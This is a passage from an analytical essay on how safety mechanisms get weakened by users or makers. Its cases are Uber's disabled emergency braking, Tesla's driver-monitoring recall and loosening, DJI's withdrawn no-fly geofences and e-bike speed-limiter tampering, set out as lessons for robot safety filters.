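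The board mentioned neither action suppression nor the disabled Volvo system in this statement. It addressed the braking design in separate findings. It found that the design increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and that Uber removed a layer of protection when it switched off the Volvo functions without fully replacing them. The board also accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

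The operator's distraction explains why nobody braked, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, so a design that depended on an operator's constant attention was likely to fail eventually. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a concurring statement.

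### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then it had gradually removed action suppression, first shortening it to less than a second to see what would happen. The car now braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the collision, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the same arithmetic, the new limit would have let the car slow by 12.9 mph instead of 5.6 mph in the lost second.

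Uber also kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking active. It moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority when both tried to brake. Uber therefore took at most nine months to solve the two technical problems that had justified switching off the Volvo system.

The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This was a weaker test than a new situation, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

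Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms after these changes, but this does not prove that action suppression had been unnecessary in Tempe, where the cars drove at up to 45 mph. When Uber resumed testing in 2018, it used improved software and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 m to stop from 45 mph but only 9 m from 25 mph, so far fewer situations require hard braking at the lower speed. Uber was able to restore the stricter emergency braking partly because its cars drove much more slowly.

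## Tesla Autopilot: defeated driver monitoring and the 2023 recall

Tesla expects its customers to watch the road, as Uber expected of its paid operator, and its cars monitor whether they do. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the scale set by the engineering standards body SAE International, meaning the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises and takes over when necessary. The monitoring is therefore a safeguard against the system's mistakes. Some owners have defeated it, and Tesla has made it less strict through software updates.

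### How the car checks for attention

For years Autopilot checked on the driver with a sensor that measured torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. The software treated a small turn of the wheel as a sign that the driver's hands were on it. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) described the warnings in 2020 Model 3 cars running Tesla's 2021 and 2022 software. When the sensor detected no torque for a while, a small grey icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, with an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. This stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers more than 400 m. Then the icon turned red and a tone sounded, followed by a double tone. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down while a continuous tone sounded, and Autosteer stayed unavailable for the rest of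 the drive.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. The sensor may accept a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone, and it may trigger a warning for one who watches the road with a hand resting lightly on the wheel. Among warnings that ended at the first stage and had video of the driver's hands, 52% began with at least one hand on the wheel. Some of those drivers may have been distracted, but the car had wrongly registered their hands as off the wheel. The 14 drivers in the study received 3,858 warnings in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, about one every three miles. Like a robot's nuisance stops, such warnings give people a reason to want the safeguard removed.

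Tesla later also began using a camera in the cabin. It can detect where a driver is looking, which is a more direct sign of attention, but it needs a clear view of the driver's eyes.

### Devices that imitate an attentive driver

Owners have defeated the torque sensor with products that act on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a driver's hands when there are none. They have defeated the camera by blocking its view or hiding their eyes from it.

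In June 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, sent a cease and desist letter to the company selling the Autopilot Buddy. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the product was sold as a "Tesla autopilot nag reduction device", and its main function was to disable the warning to drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The agency gave the company ten days to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States.

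NHTSA could do this because the law treats such add-ons as motor vehicle equipment, which the agency regulates. It therefore has power over sellers but little over owners who improvise. Most people in the German study of 2006 also improvised, and a ban on products would not have stopped them. There seem to be no published figures on how many Tesla owners have used a device or an improvised substitute.

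### 467 crashes and a weak check

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded an earlier inquiry into Autopilot to an engineering analysis, EA22002. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

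The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

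NHTSA attributed the crashes to Autopilot's design as well as to careless drivers. After comparing Autopilot with other makers' systems, it concluded that Autopilot invited confidence because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while its "weak driver engagement system" did too little to keep people attentive. The agency called the resulting misuse foreseeable. Its summary gives no crash rate per mile, so the 467 crashes show how Autopilot drivers crashed but not whether they crashed more often than they would have without it.

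In the defect report it filed on 12 December 2023, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might be too weak and too easy to overlook to prevent driver misuse. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, describes the recall as voluntary and the cars as safe to drive. According to the notice, whenever Autosteer is on, the driver is still operating the vehicle, is responsible for its movement and must keep their hands on the wheel. On Tesla's account, the defect was that the car did too little to hold drivers to these duties, and the recall neither disabled Autosteer nor restricted what it could do.

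### Five changes by software update

Recall 23V838 covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads. Tesla sent the remedy over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers confused about which functions are on | An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with a single pull of the control. With it, steering by accident switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably |
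| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights and similar controls |
| Drivers disengage right after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

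The update spread quickly, reaching 1,821,966 vehicles, or 90%, by the first quarterly report in May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures count cars that have the new software and do not measure how many owners turned on the optional setting.

### The query into whether the recall worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes since the update, the agency's first tests of updated cars, and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

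The agency had found 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, and it sorted them into the same three groups as before.

| Type of crash | In EA22002 | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix hardly changed, although a remedy aimed at inattention should have reduced the first group most. Twenty crashes are too few to tell whether that group's share fell. If the update had cut its true share from 45% to 30%, a sample of 20 would still contain nine or more such crashes about one time in nine. The mix would also stay the same if the update had prevented the same proportion of every type of crash. A better test would compare crashes per mile with and without the remedy, and NHTSA asked Tesla for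 the weekly mileage needed to do this.

In the last group of five crashes, according to NHTSA, steering cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control running. The optional setting is meant to prevent this, so the five drivers had probably not turned it on. NHTSA noted that the setting was not the default on cars that received the remedy in the field, and that owners had to find it in a menu. The agency's testers could change it while driving.

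The agency's test centre compared the warnings before and after the update and could not identify any difference in when they began if the cabin camera was obscured. The test was preliminary and does not show how the update performs when the camera works normally. It suggests that a driver who blocks the camera can lose much of what the recall added. Some of the recalled cars had no cabin camera.

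Within five months of announcing the recall remedy, Tesla changed part of it on cars it had already counted as repaired. The company adjusted the sensitivity and sample window of the closer monitoring that begins when a driver turns on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter to explain the change, but did not specify whether it made the monitoring stricter or looser.

Tesla also issued updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce collisions in turn lanes at high speed, both problems that NHTSA had raised before the recall. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had left these updates out of it. An update outside a recall can make cars safer just as quickly, but the maker does not have to account for withdrawing it later as it would for a recall remedy.

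NHTSA did not appear to have announced an outcome by late 2026. Its request for information also excludes Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, where most of the later loosening has happened.

### What reminders teach drivers

Every part of the remedy except the optional setting is based on the assumption that drivers pay more attention when reminders are more prominent or stricter, or when penalties are harsher. The best evidence on this comes from Mueller and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. They lent a Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month.

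| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage warning | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the loud stages, and the rate of escalation fell by 64%. They also triggered 26% more quiet warnings, because they let go of the wheel more often and waited for the icon. After a warning ended, they took both hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Around the warnings, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. Multiplying the warning rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes of warnings per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth, though individual warnings became shorter.

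Mueller and colleagues call these short lapses "windows of opportunity". They are probably safer than long ones, since the risk of a crash grows with the time a driver looks away. But the drivers had learned the system's timing, and the reminders could not distinguish a driver who was watching the road from one who had learned when to touch the wheel. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that people taught to equate attention with nudging the wheel will do just that.

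The fall from 80% to 43% may have a simpler cause. In the first week, most warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so holding it lightly didn't prevent them. A safeguard that interrupts careful and careless people alike gives the careful ones little reason to stay careful. The warnings also distracted drivers, who looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage warning but only 56% during it, because they had turned to the screen to read it.

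Penalties seem to have worked better than reminders. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects that person gradually learning. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. The recall's one-week suspension is a harsher version of the lockout, and on this thin evidence it may be the most useful of the recall's five parts.

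The study had no comparison group with stricter or gentler reminders, Tesla updated the software during the study, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. A second IIHS study came closer to a comparison because Volvo changed the attention reminders before the last group began. It followed 29 people in Volvo S90 cars with Pilot Assist, a similar system. The last group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, while distraction in the other groups grew as the weeks passed. The researchers could not say whether the software explained the difference, and they had also recruited the last group differently. Earlier, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

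The research shows that reminders change drivers' behaviour and that drivers adapt to whatever the sensor measures, but it does not yet show that stricter reminders make them more attentive. A carmaker that updates its cars over the air could easily test this by sending different settings to randomly chosen groups of cars, but none appears to have published such a trial.

### Full Self-Driving and the easing of reminders

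Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. It too is a Level 2 system, and Tesla has added "(Supervised)" to its name. Tesla has steadily relaxed its checks on FSD drivers in the United States.

Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release*, from a site friendly to the company, describes how Tesla loosened its monitoring over time. In 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed that the steering-wheel reminder would be "gradually reduced, proportionate to improved safety", with the camera taking over. Several later versions loosened the monitoring further but made it harder for owners to trick. In 2026, Musk confirmed that version 14.3.3 reminded drivers significantly less. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, citing the electric-car site Electrek, US drivers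 have been able to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed since Tesla switched Full Self-Driving to camera monitoring in 2024.

Part of this is defensible, because the torque sensor warned many people whose hands were on the wheel, and a camera that tracks the eyes can be both less annoying and harder to fool by nudging the wheel. Allowing phone use is harder to defend. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would allow drivers to "text and drive essentially" within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. On 4 December a Tesla owner asked him whether version 14.2.1 allowed it, and he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that this was illegal. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) notes that only Montana has no ban, that the driver bears the liability,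 and that five attention violations can still lead to a suspension.

According to EVANNEX's *Tesla might allow 'text and drive' while using FSD*, Musk's reason is that drivers who want to text turn FSD off, text while steering by hand, and then turn it back on, which he called "less safe". This is a real drawback of a strict safeguard, and carmakers face the same problem with lane-keeping systems that drivers switch off.

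Whether loosening driver monitoring reduces risk depends on how many drivers now switch FSD off to text and how many would start texting if the car tolerated it. Suppose that texting while steering by hand is ten times as risky as supervising FSD attentively, and texting with FSD on is three times as risky. Each driver who would otherwise have switched FSD off then cuts the risk by seven units, and each driver who texts only because the car now tolerates it adds two. On these invented numbers, loosening reduces the total risk only if it creates fewer than 3.5 new texters for every driver it keeps from switching FSD off. Tesla could estimate the size of the first group from its logs by counting how often drivers switch FSD off and on again within a minute or so, but Musk gave shareholders no such count.

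Teslarati's second argument is that FSD reportedly averages millions of miles per crash and now does better than human drivers in many situations. Even if so, that record comes from using the software with drivers whom the car kept reminding to look up. It is weak evidence about how the software would do with drivers who are texting, just as a thousand safe shifts with a wide safety margin are weak evidence about a narrow one.

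In Europe, by contrast, Tesla has made its driver monitoring stricter. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved an update that warns drivers earlier, requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, and records a full violation for anyone distracted during a manoeuvre. RDW tested the update on its own track and on public roads, and ten other countries have recognised the approval. In the United States, NHTSA tested the recall remedy only after Tesla had released it. This difference in timing may partly explain why the European version is stricter, though Dutch officials may also have wanted stricter monitoring.

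### Owners who film themselves

By August 2026, some Tesla owners were defeating the driver monitor and posting videos of it as entertainment. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) described clips of owners sleeping, working on a laptop and watching live television while the car drove. One man filmed himself playing a video game all the way to his destination and boasted that he had beaten the camera. NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. These clips do not show how common the behaviour is, because people post what gets attention, some clips may be staged, and sleeping drivers whom nobody films go unrecorded unless they crash.

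In September 2026 Musk shared a video in which a 98-year-old Tesla owner admitted to not watching the road (Lambert, 2026, *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*). Two months later, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasted Musk's claim that FSD gives older people "safer mobility" with the fine print, which required the 93-year-old in Tesla's own advertisement to watch the road. The German surveys found a similar gap between the official rule and what people in authority seemed to want.

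On 10 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary to ask for action. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his demand that NHTSA ensure "adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse". He asked whether the agency knew of the videos and whether it had evaluated the monitoring when something obstructed the camera or drivers interfered with its view of their eyes. NHTSA had tested Autopilot with an obscured camera two years earlier and got the poor result described above.

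According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese account of the letter, Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that some Teslas show when they detect drowsiness. The message tells the driver to stay focused with FSD. He argued that tired drivers might take this as advice to switch FSD on.

Neither Tesla nor the government immediately replied to Reuters. Tesla still says Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. That is hard to reconcile with its software, which has let FSD drivers take their hands off at any speed since 2024.

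### Loosening by the owner and loosening by the maker

An owner who fits a device to the steering wheel to defeat driver monitoring knowingly weakens the safeguard in one car and breaks the rules of use. The maker can update the software to detect such devices, as Tesla did in several FSD versions, and a regulator can pursue the seller. When the maker loosens monitoring through a software update, the change reaches every car of that model and breaks no rule of use, because the maker writes the rules. Drivers decide only whether to install the update, and many will notice only that the car has become less irritating.

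If the car stops reminding drivers to pay attention, they no longer need a gadget to silence it, so a drop in gadget use may mean only that the safeguard has become weaker. An inspector who found fewer gadgets in the 2026 fleet than in 2018 could wrongly conclude that drivers had become more careful.

Updates also make it hard to hold the maker accountable. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, after nine crashes in which the software failed to warn drivers quickly enough in fog and other poor conditions. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla, three of the nine would not have happened with newer software. That may be true, and it is an advantage of updates, but investigators then spend months on a version that has largely gone from the roads, while the version now in use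 may warn drivers earlier about fog and later about their phones. In the same investigation, the agency asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about texting, so it has begun to treat what a chief executive tells customers as part of how the safeguard works.

A robot's safety filter is probably at greater risk of being loosened by its maker than defeated by its users. The maker would hold the pooled records needed for a sound decision to cut a safety margin, but it would also receive the complaints about every nuisance stop and would sell more robots if those stops were rarer. Tesla is in the same position with its driver reminders. It has published neither the data nor the threshold that would justify easing them each time, so outsiders cannot check whether the reminders fell in proportion to improved safety.

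## Drone no-fly limits and e-bike speed limiters

Tesla's driver monitoring protects both the driver and others on the road, but the software limits on some cheaper products mostly benefit other people, while the owner bears most of the inconvenience. Software that stops a drone from flying near a runway protects airline passengers. Cutting out an electric bicycle's motor at 25 km/h protects pedestrians, though it protects the rider too. The drone limit was largely the voluntary work of one company, DJI of Shenzhen, the world's largest drone maker, which has since withdrawn it. European law requires the bicycle limit, but individual owners remove it from their own bicycles.

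### How the drone limit worked

Geofencing compares a vehicle's satellite position with a map of closed areas. DJI introduced it in 2013. Fortune (2015) described a system that warned the pilot near a restricted area and kept the drone from entering. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports, from DJI's own documents, that a drone inside a closed zone would not take off, and that one reaching the border slowed down and hovered. If a drone got inside anyway, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it only sideways on the way down. In effect, this was a safety filter, with hovering and landing as its fallbacks and a human pilot in place of the planner.

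After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI added the Washington area to the no-fly zones on its map. Later that year it began adding temporary zones, such as stadiums during matches.

Pilots could unlock some zones on their own after identifying themselves with a phone number or credit card. For stricter zones, they had to apply to DJI. In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, told Hollister that a person looked at every application. DJI had staff working on them around the clock and tried to answer within an hour.

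Owners who wanted to get around the block could. Some interfered with the drone's satellite reception, and others used altered flight software or add-on parts from a small market. Welsh said the system was never going to stop a bad actor. But it could stop a beginner who had just bought a drone in a shop and did not know where the airport's airspace began, and for that person a block works better than written rules. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, wrote that there was substantial evidence that geofencing "contributed significantly to aviation safety", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

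The system was weakest for newly closed areas, because a drone learned of a temporary closure only if its owner connected to the internet before the flight. In January 2025, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and made a hole in its wing. DJI had let pilots unlock the zone over the fires themselves because firefighters needed to fly there too. A stricter block might not have prevented the collision, since Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* notes that the aircraft's path that day appeared to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions.

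### What lawful pilots complained about

Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, where a pilot needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For many flights, an automated system, LAANC, grants it almost immediately. A roof inspector with FAA permission still had to wait for DJI's approval. If the FAA's permission covered one hour and DJI took an hour to reply, the job was lost.

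Emergency services had a stronger complaint. Wayne Baker, who handles public safety at DJI, said that police and fire agencies sometimes ran into the restrictions daily or weekly, citing the search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had set up a programme to clear such agencies in advance, but it still failed when pilots moved to another area or changed their logins. DJI could not name a case when asked whether a delay had ever led to a death. Its map of more than 1,000 drone rescues shows that drones are useful in emergencies but gives little information about the harm done by unlocking delays.

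DJI's map was also wrong in places, or at least different from the official one. DJI explained that it had drawn the zones around airports from international standards, which did not always match the FAA's data. In Europe, pilots sometimes could not take off even outside any official zone, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*.

Most of these nuisance stops happened because the drone could detect its location but not whether its pilot had permission to fly there. A DJI spokesman told Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity* that the company could not tailor the map to each user because authorisations depend on who is flying. That was a serious obstacle until LAANC introduced digital approvals. DJI and the FAA could then, in principle, have let an approval unlock the drone automatically, which would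 have spared the roof inspector the second wait while still blocking pilots without permission. The firefighter in an unfamiliar area would still have needed a faster route.

### From blocks to warnings

In January 2024, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones, which blocked flight, with "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert and may carry on. It started in the United Kingdom and several European countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June and the remaining countries under the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, in January 2025. The United States followed from 13 January 2025. Pilots had to accept the update in the flight app, so the American fleet did not change overnight, as a fleet of Teslas can.

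No authority had told DJI to block flights, and the company seems to have stopped without being told to. The FAA told Hunterbrook that it does not require geofencing, and had earlier told Bloomberg Government that it had no legal authority over geofencing maps. It does require pilots to obtain permission and most drones to broadcast an identifying signal, called Remote ID, that works like a number plate. A US bill to make geofencing compulsory stalled, according to Fortune.

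European rules go somewhat further. Since January 2024, according to DJI's European notice, manufacturers have had to let users download and display the official map of restricted zones, but the operator is responsible for obeying it. Manufacturers don't have to block flights into those zones. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* reported that in January 2026 DJI removed its own zone data from drones that carry an EU class label, which now rely only on the national authorities' maps.

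Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators had left geofencing voluntary because DJI, which had most of the market, already did it. Welsh replied that one firm's practice is not a good reason to leave a safety matter unregulated. That may be right in principle, but it doesn't explain why regulators left it voluntary. If they had relied on DJI's block, no rule replaced that safeguard when it disappeared.

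DJI also considered keeping hard blocks around only the most sensitive sites, but rejected the idea because it believed the operator should always decide. Baker argued that a military base puts up its own fence and does not expect carmakers to do it. The comparison is weaker for drones, because a site needs legal authority as well as equipment to stop one. According to Baker, New York's police were still asking Congress for that authority.

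Some observers suspected retaliation, because the American announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning Chinese drones. DJI denied any political motive. Its European rollout had begun a year earlier, so politics was probably not the main reason, though it could have influenced the date of the American announcement. Welsh played down the staff savings but conceded that the burden of unlocking requests had been "growing exponentially".

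### Sightings before and after

DJI claimed in January 2025 that the European change had brought no evidence of increased risk, but it published no figures. The most regular American data come from reports of drones near airports that pilots, citizens and police send to the FAA. The Debrief gives the figures for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives those for later quarters.

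| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | | 532 | |
| October to December | | 304 | |

The doubling in Magill's headline is seasonal, since people fly more in warm weather. In the quarter when DJI changed its American drones, reports were about 26% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier. A year later they had fallen by 22%, back to the 2024 level. If the withdrawal had a lasting effect, reports should have stayed high in 2026, especially as more pilots accepted the update. The temporary rise may be partly due to publicity, because public worry about drones was unusually high that winter.

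Sightings, however, are a poor measure of incursions. In June 2026, an airliner crew reported a possible drone near Newark and another pilot reported hitting one near New York's Kennedy airport, but investigators found no evidence of a drone in either case. The number of sightings depends on how many people look up and what they take for a drone. Reporting errors could easily hide a modest rise in real incursions, so the table rules out only a dramatic effect.

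The US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year*. But 184 of them came from the two Los Angeles fires, which started before DJI loosened its no-fly limits in the US and kept burning afterward. The other 34 are about twice the earlier yearly average of 18. That increase might reflect the looser limits, more drones, a worse fire season or more careful counting.

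Receivers that pick up Remote ID signals give better data because they record where each drone flew. Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, used them around several US airports for the FAA. Their records run from November 2023 to November 2024, when DJI's US flight blocks were still working, and already include flights above the general 400-foot ceiling and close to airfields. The researchers warned that removing the blocks raised further concerns about incursions, but they could not test this with their data. They also had little access to large hub airports, where the blocks mattered most.

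In a later figure from FAA-funded research, reported by DroneXL (2026), 58% of flights in mapped areas around airports exceeded the altitude limit shown on the FAA's map. DroneXL blamed the missing geofence. The figure shows poor compliance, but its cause can't be established without a matching figure for the same places before January 2025. Someone could settle the question fairly easily by counting DJI drones inside the old no-fly zones before and after that date, using only receivers that were running in both periods.

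Enforcement now mostly comes after the flight. The FAA (2026) reported that it had fined several operators in 2025 and suspended or revoked licences. It has to identify pilots before it can punish them, but drones under 250 grams need not broadcast Remote ID. Tom Adams of DroneShield, which sells drone detection and so benefits from doubts about compliance, argued in Commercial UAV News that compliance among older drones was probably low as well. The weight exemption is still a clear gap, and the drone that hit the firefighting aircraft was probably light enough to be exempt.

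### E-bike and scooter limiters

An electric bicycle, or e-bike, adds motor power to the rider's pedalling. The European Union treats it as an ordinary bicycle only if the motor's continuous rated power is at most 250 watts and its assistance fades out by 25 km/h. A faster e-bike counts as a moped or similar vehicle, which needs type approval and usually insurance and a number plate. Most US states allow assistance up to 20 mph (32 km/h) for two classes of e-bike and 28 mph (45 km/h) for a third. For electric scooters, the law limits top speed instead, such as to 20 km/h in Germany and 25 km/h in France.

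On many e-bikes, a magnet on the wheel passes a sensor on the frame once per turn. The controller multiplies the number of turns per second, n, by the wheel's circumference, C, to get the speed:

v = C × n

A wheel with a circumference of 2.2 m turns 3.16 times a second at the 25 km/h (6.94 m/s) limit. Above that speed the motor stops helping, but the rider can still go faster by pedaling or rolling downhill. A scooter's controller usually calculates speed from the rotation of the motor, which sits inside the wheel.

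Some of the e-bike tuning kits on sale get around the speed limiter by reporting a lower speed than the real one to the controller. Others change the controller's stored settings through software or replace the controller. Most kits leave the bicycle looking the same.

A 10 km commute takes 24 minutes at 25 km/h and about 17 at 35 km/h, so a rider who could hold the higher speed both ways would save around 50 hours over 220 days of commuting a year. Traffic lights would reduce that saving. With one second to react and braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows from about 13 m to 21.5 m, and the energy in a collision nearly doubles. Other people bear part of this added danger, though only the rider saves time.

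The European standard for e-bikes, EN 15194, has a clause against tampering by ordinary users with commonly available tools, equipment or parts. Manufacturers have to keep speed and power settings out of users' reach, and to prevent foreseeable interference with the sensors or compensate for it, for example by checking whether a speed signal is plausible. What counts as commonly available can change, since a kit that thousands of people can order online becomes a common part. Bosch, a large supplier of e-bike motors, has shipped software since about 2020 that reduces assistance when it detects tampering, and kit sellers have tried to evade that detection.

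Lawmakers have targeted both riders and sellers. In 2019 France made tampering with an e-bike's limiter a criminal offence, punishable by up to a year in prison. Since January 2025 California has banned the sale of products that make an e-bike go faster than its legal definition allows, much as the US road safety regulator pursued the maker of the Autopilot gadget. In October 2025 New York City imposed a 15 mph (24 km/h) speed limit on e-bikes, which is below the speed at which many legal motors cut out, so riders there must keep to the limit themselves.

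It is hard to establish how many riders have altered their e-bikes. Speed cameras can't identify altered ones, because a strong cyclist may legally ride at 35 km/h, so police need a roller bench that shows the speed at which the motor stops helping. Police also tend to test bicycles that look fast. Suppose that owners have altered 100 of 1,000 passing e-bikes, and that officers stop 50 suspicious ones and find that 40 are altered. The police would report a rate of 80% when the true rate was 10%. Rider surveys probably underestimate the rate, because riders who answer truthfully may be confessing to an offence. A sound estimate would require roadside tests of randomly chosen bicycles, and random testing would also have settled the German dispute about machine guards.

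### Whether a voluntary limit lasts

DJI kept its no-fly block for about eleven years, although no law required it. Mary-Lou Smulders of Dedrone, another seller of drone detection, suggested in Commercial UAV News that DJI adopted it to help authorities accept drones. If so, the block helped DJI while regulators were still deciding how to treat drones. By 2025 regulators had written their rules, and DJI faced a possible American ban with or without the block. A co-founder of Universal Robots explained the strict limits on early collaborative robots in a similar way, saying they help win over new customers.

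Smulders also mentioned competition from rivals such as Autel and Skydio, which imposed no such block. She knew of no other firm that had imposed one, although Fortune reported in 2015 that 3D Robotics offered its own version. Welsh, arguing the customers' side, said drivers would switch brands if their car refused to go where they had permission to drive.

The market figures make competition a doubtful main cause. DJI's drones accounted for more than 96% of US drone operations in the research described by Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. That research used Remote ID data, which miss drones that do not broadcast, but even the lower estimate of 70% to 80% in Commercial UAV News leaves rivals with a small share. Few customers had left. Complaints from police and fire agencies, a growing number of unlocking requests and official maps that contradicted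 DJI's own probably mattered more. A maker with a smaller market share would also have faced pressure from competitors.

In an invented example, a firm sells 100,000 drones a year at a profit of $200 each. Its no-fly block drives away 3% of buyers, which costs $600,000, and the staff who handle unlocking requests cost another $300,000. The block prevents disruption that would have cost airlines and passengers $5 million a year. That is far more than the $900,000 the firm loses, but the firm receives none of it. If the law required every maker to install the block, buyers could not switch to an unrestricted rival, and the firm's cost would fall to roughly the $300,000 for staff.

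European e-bike makers lose little by fitting a speed limiter, because no law-abiding competitor can sell an ordinary bicycle that assists up to 35 km/h. A maker that left the limiter out would risk its legal status. Manufacturers have therefore kept it even though many customers would like more speed. Those customers turn to sellers of kits to alter their bicycles, and the authorities have to find the altered bicycles one by one.

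A weak rule can also fail to preserve a stricter voluntary practice. European law required drone makers to show pilots a map, and DJI had gone further by adding a barrier to flying in restricted zones. Because the map was enough to comply, DJI could accurately describe removing the barrier as alignment with the regulations. A robot maker could do the same with a strict safety filter if the rules required only a warning.

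## Safety filters beneath learned robot planners: what strictness costs

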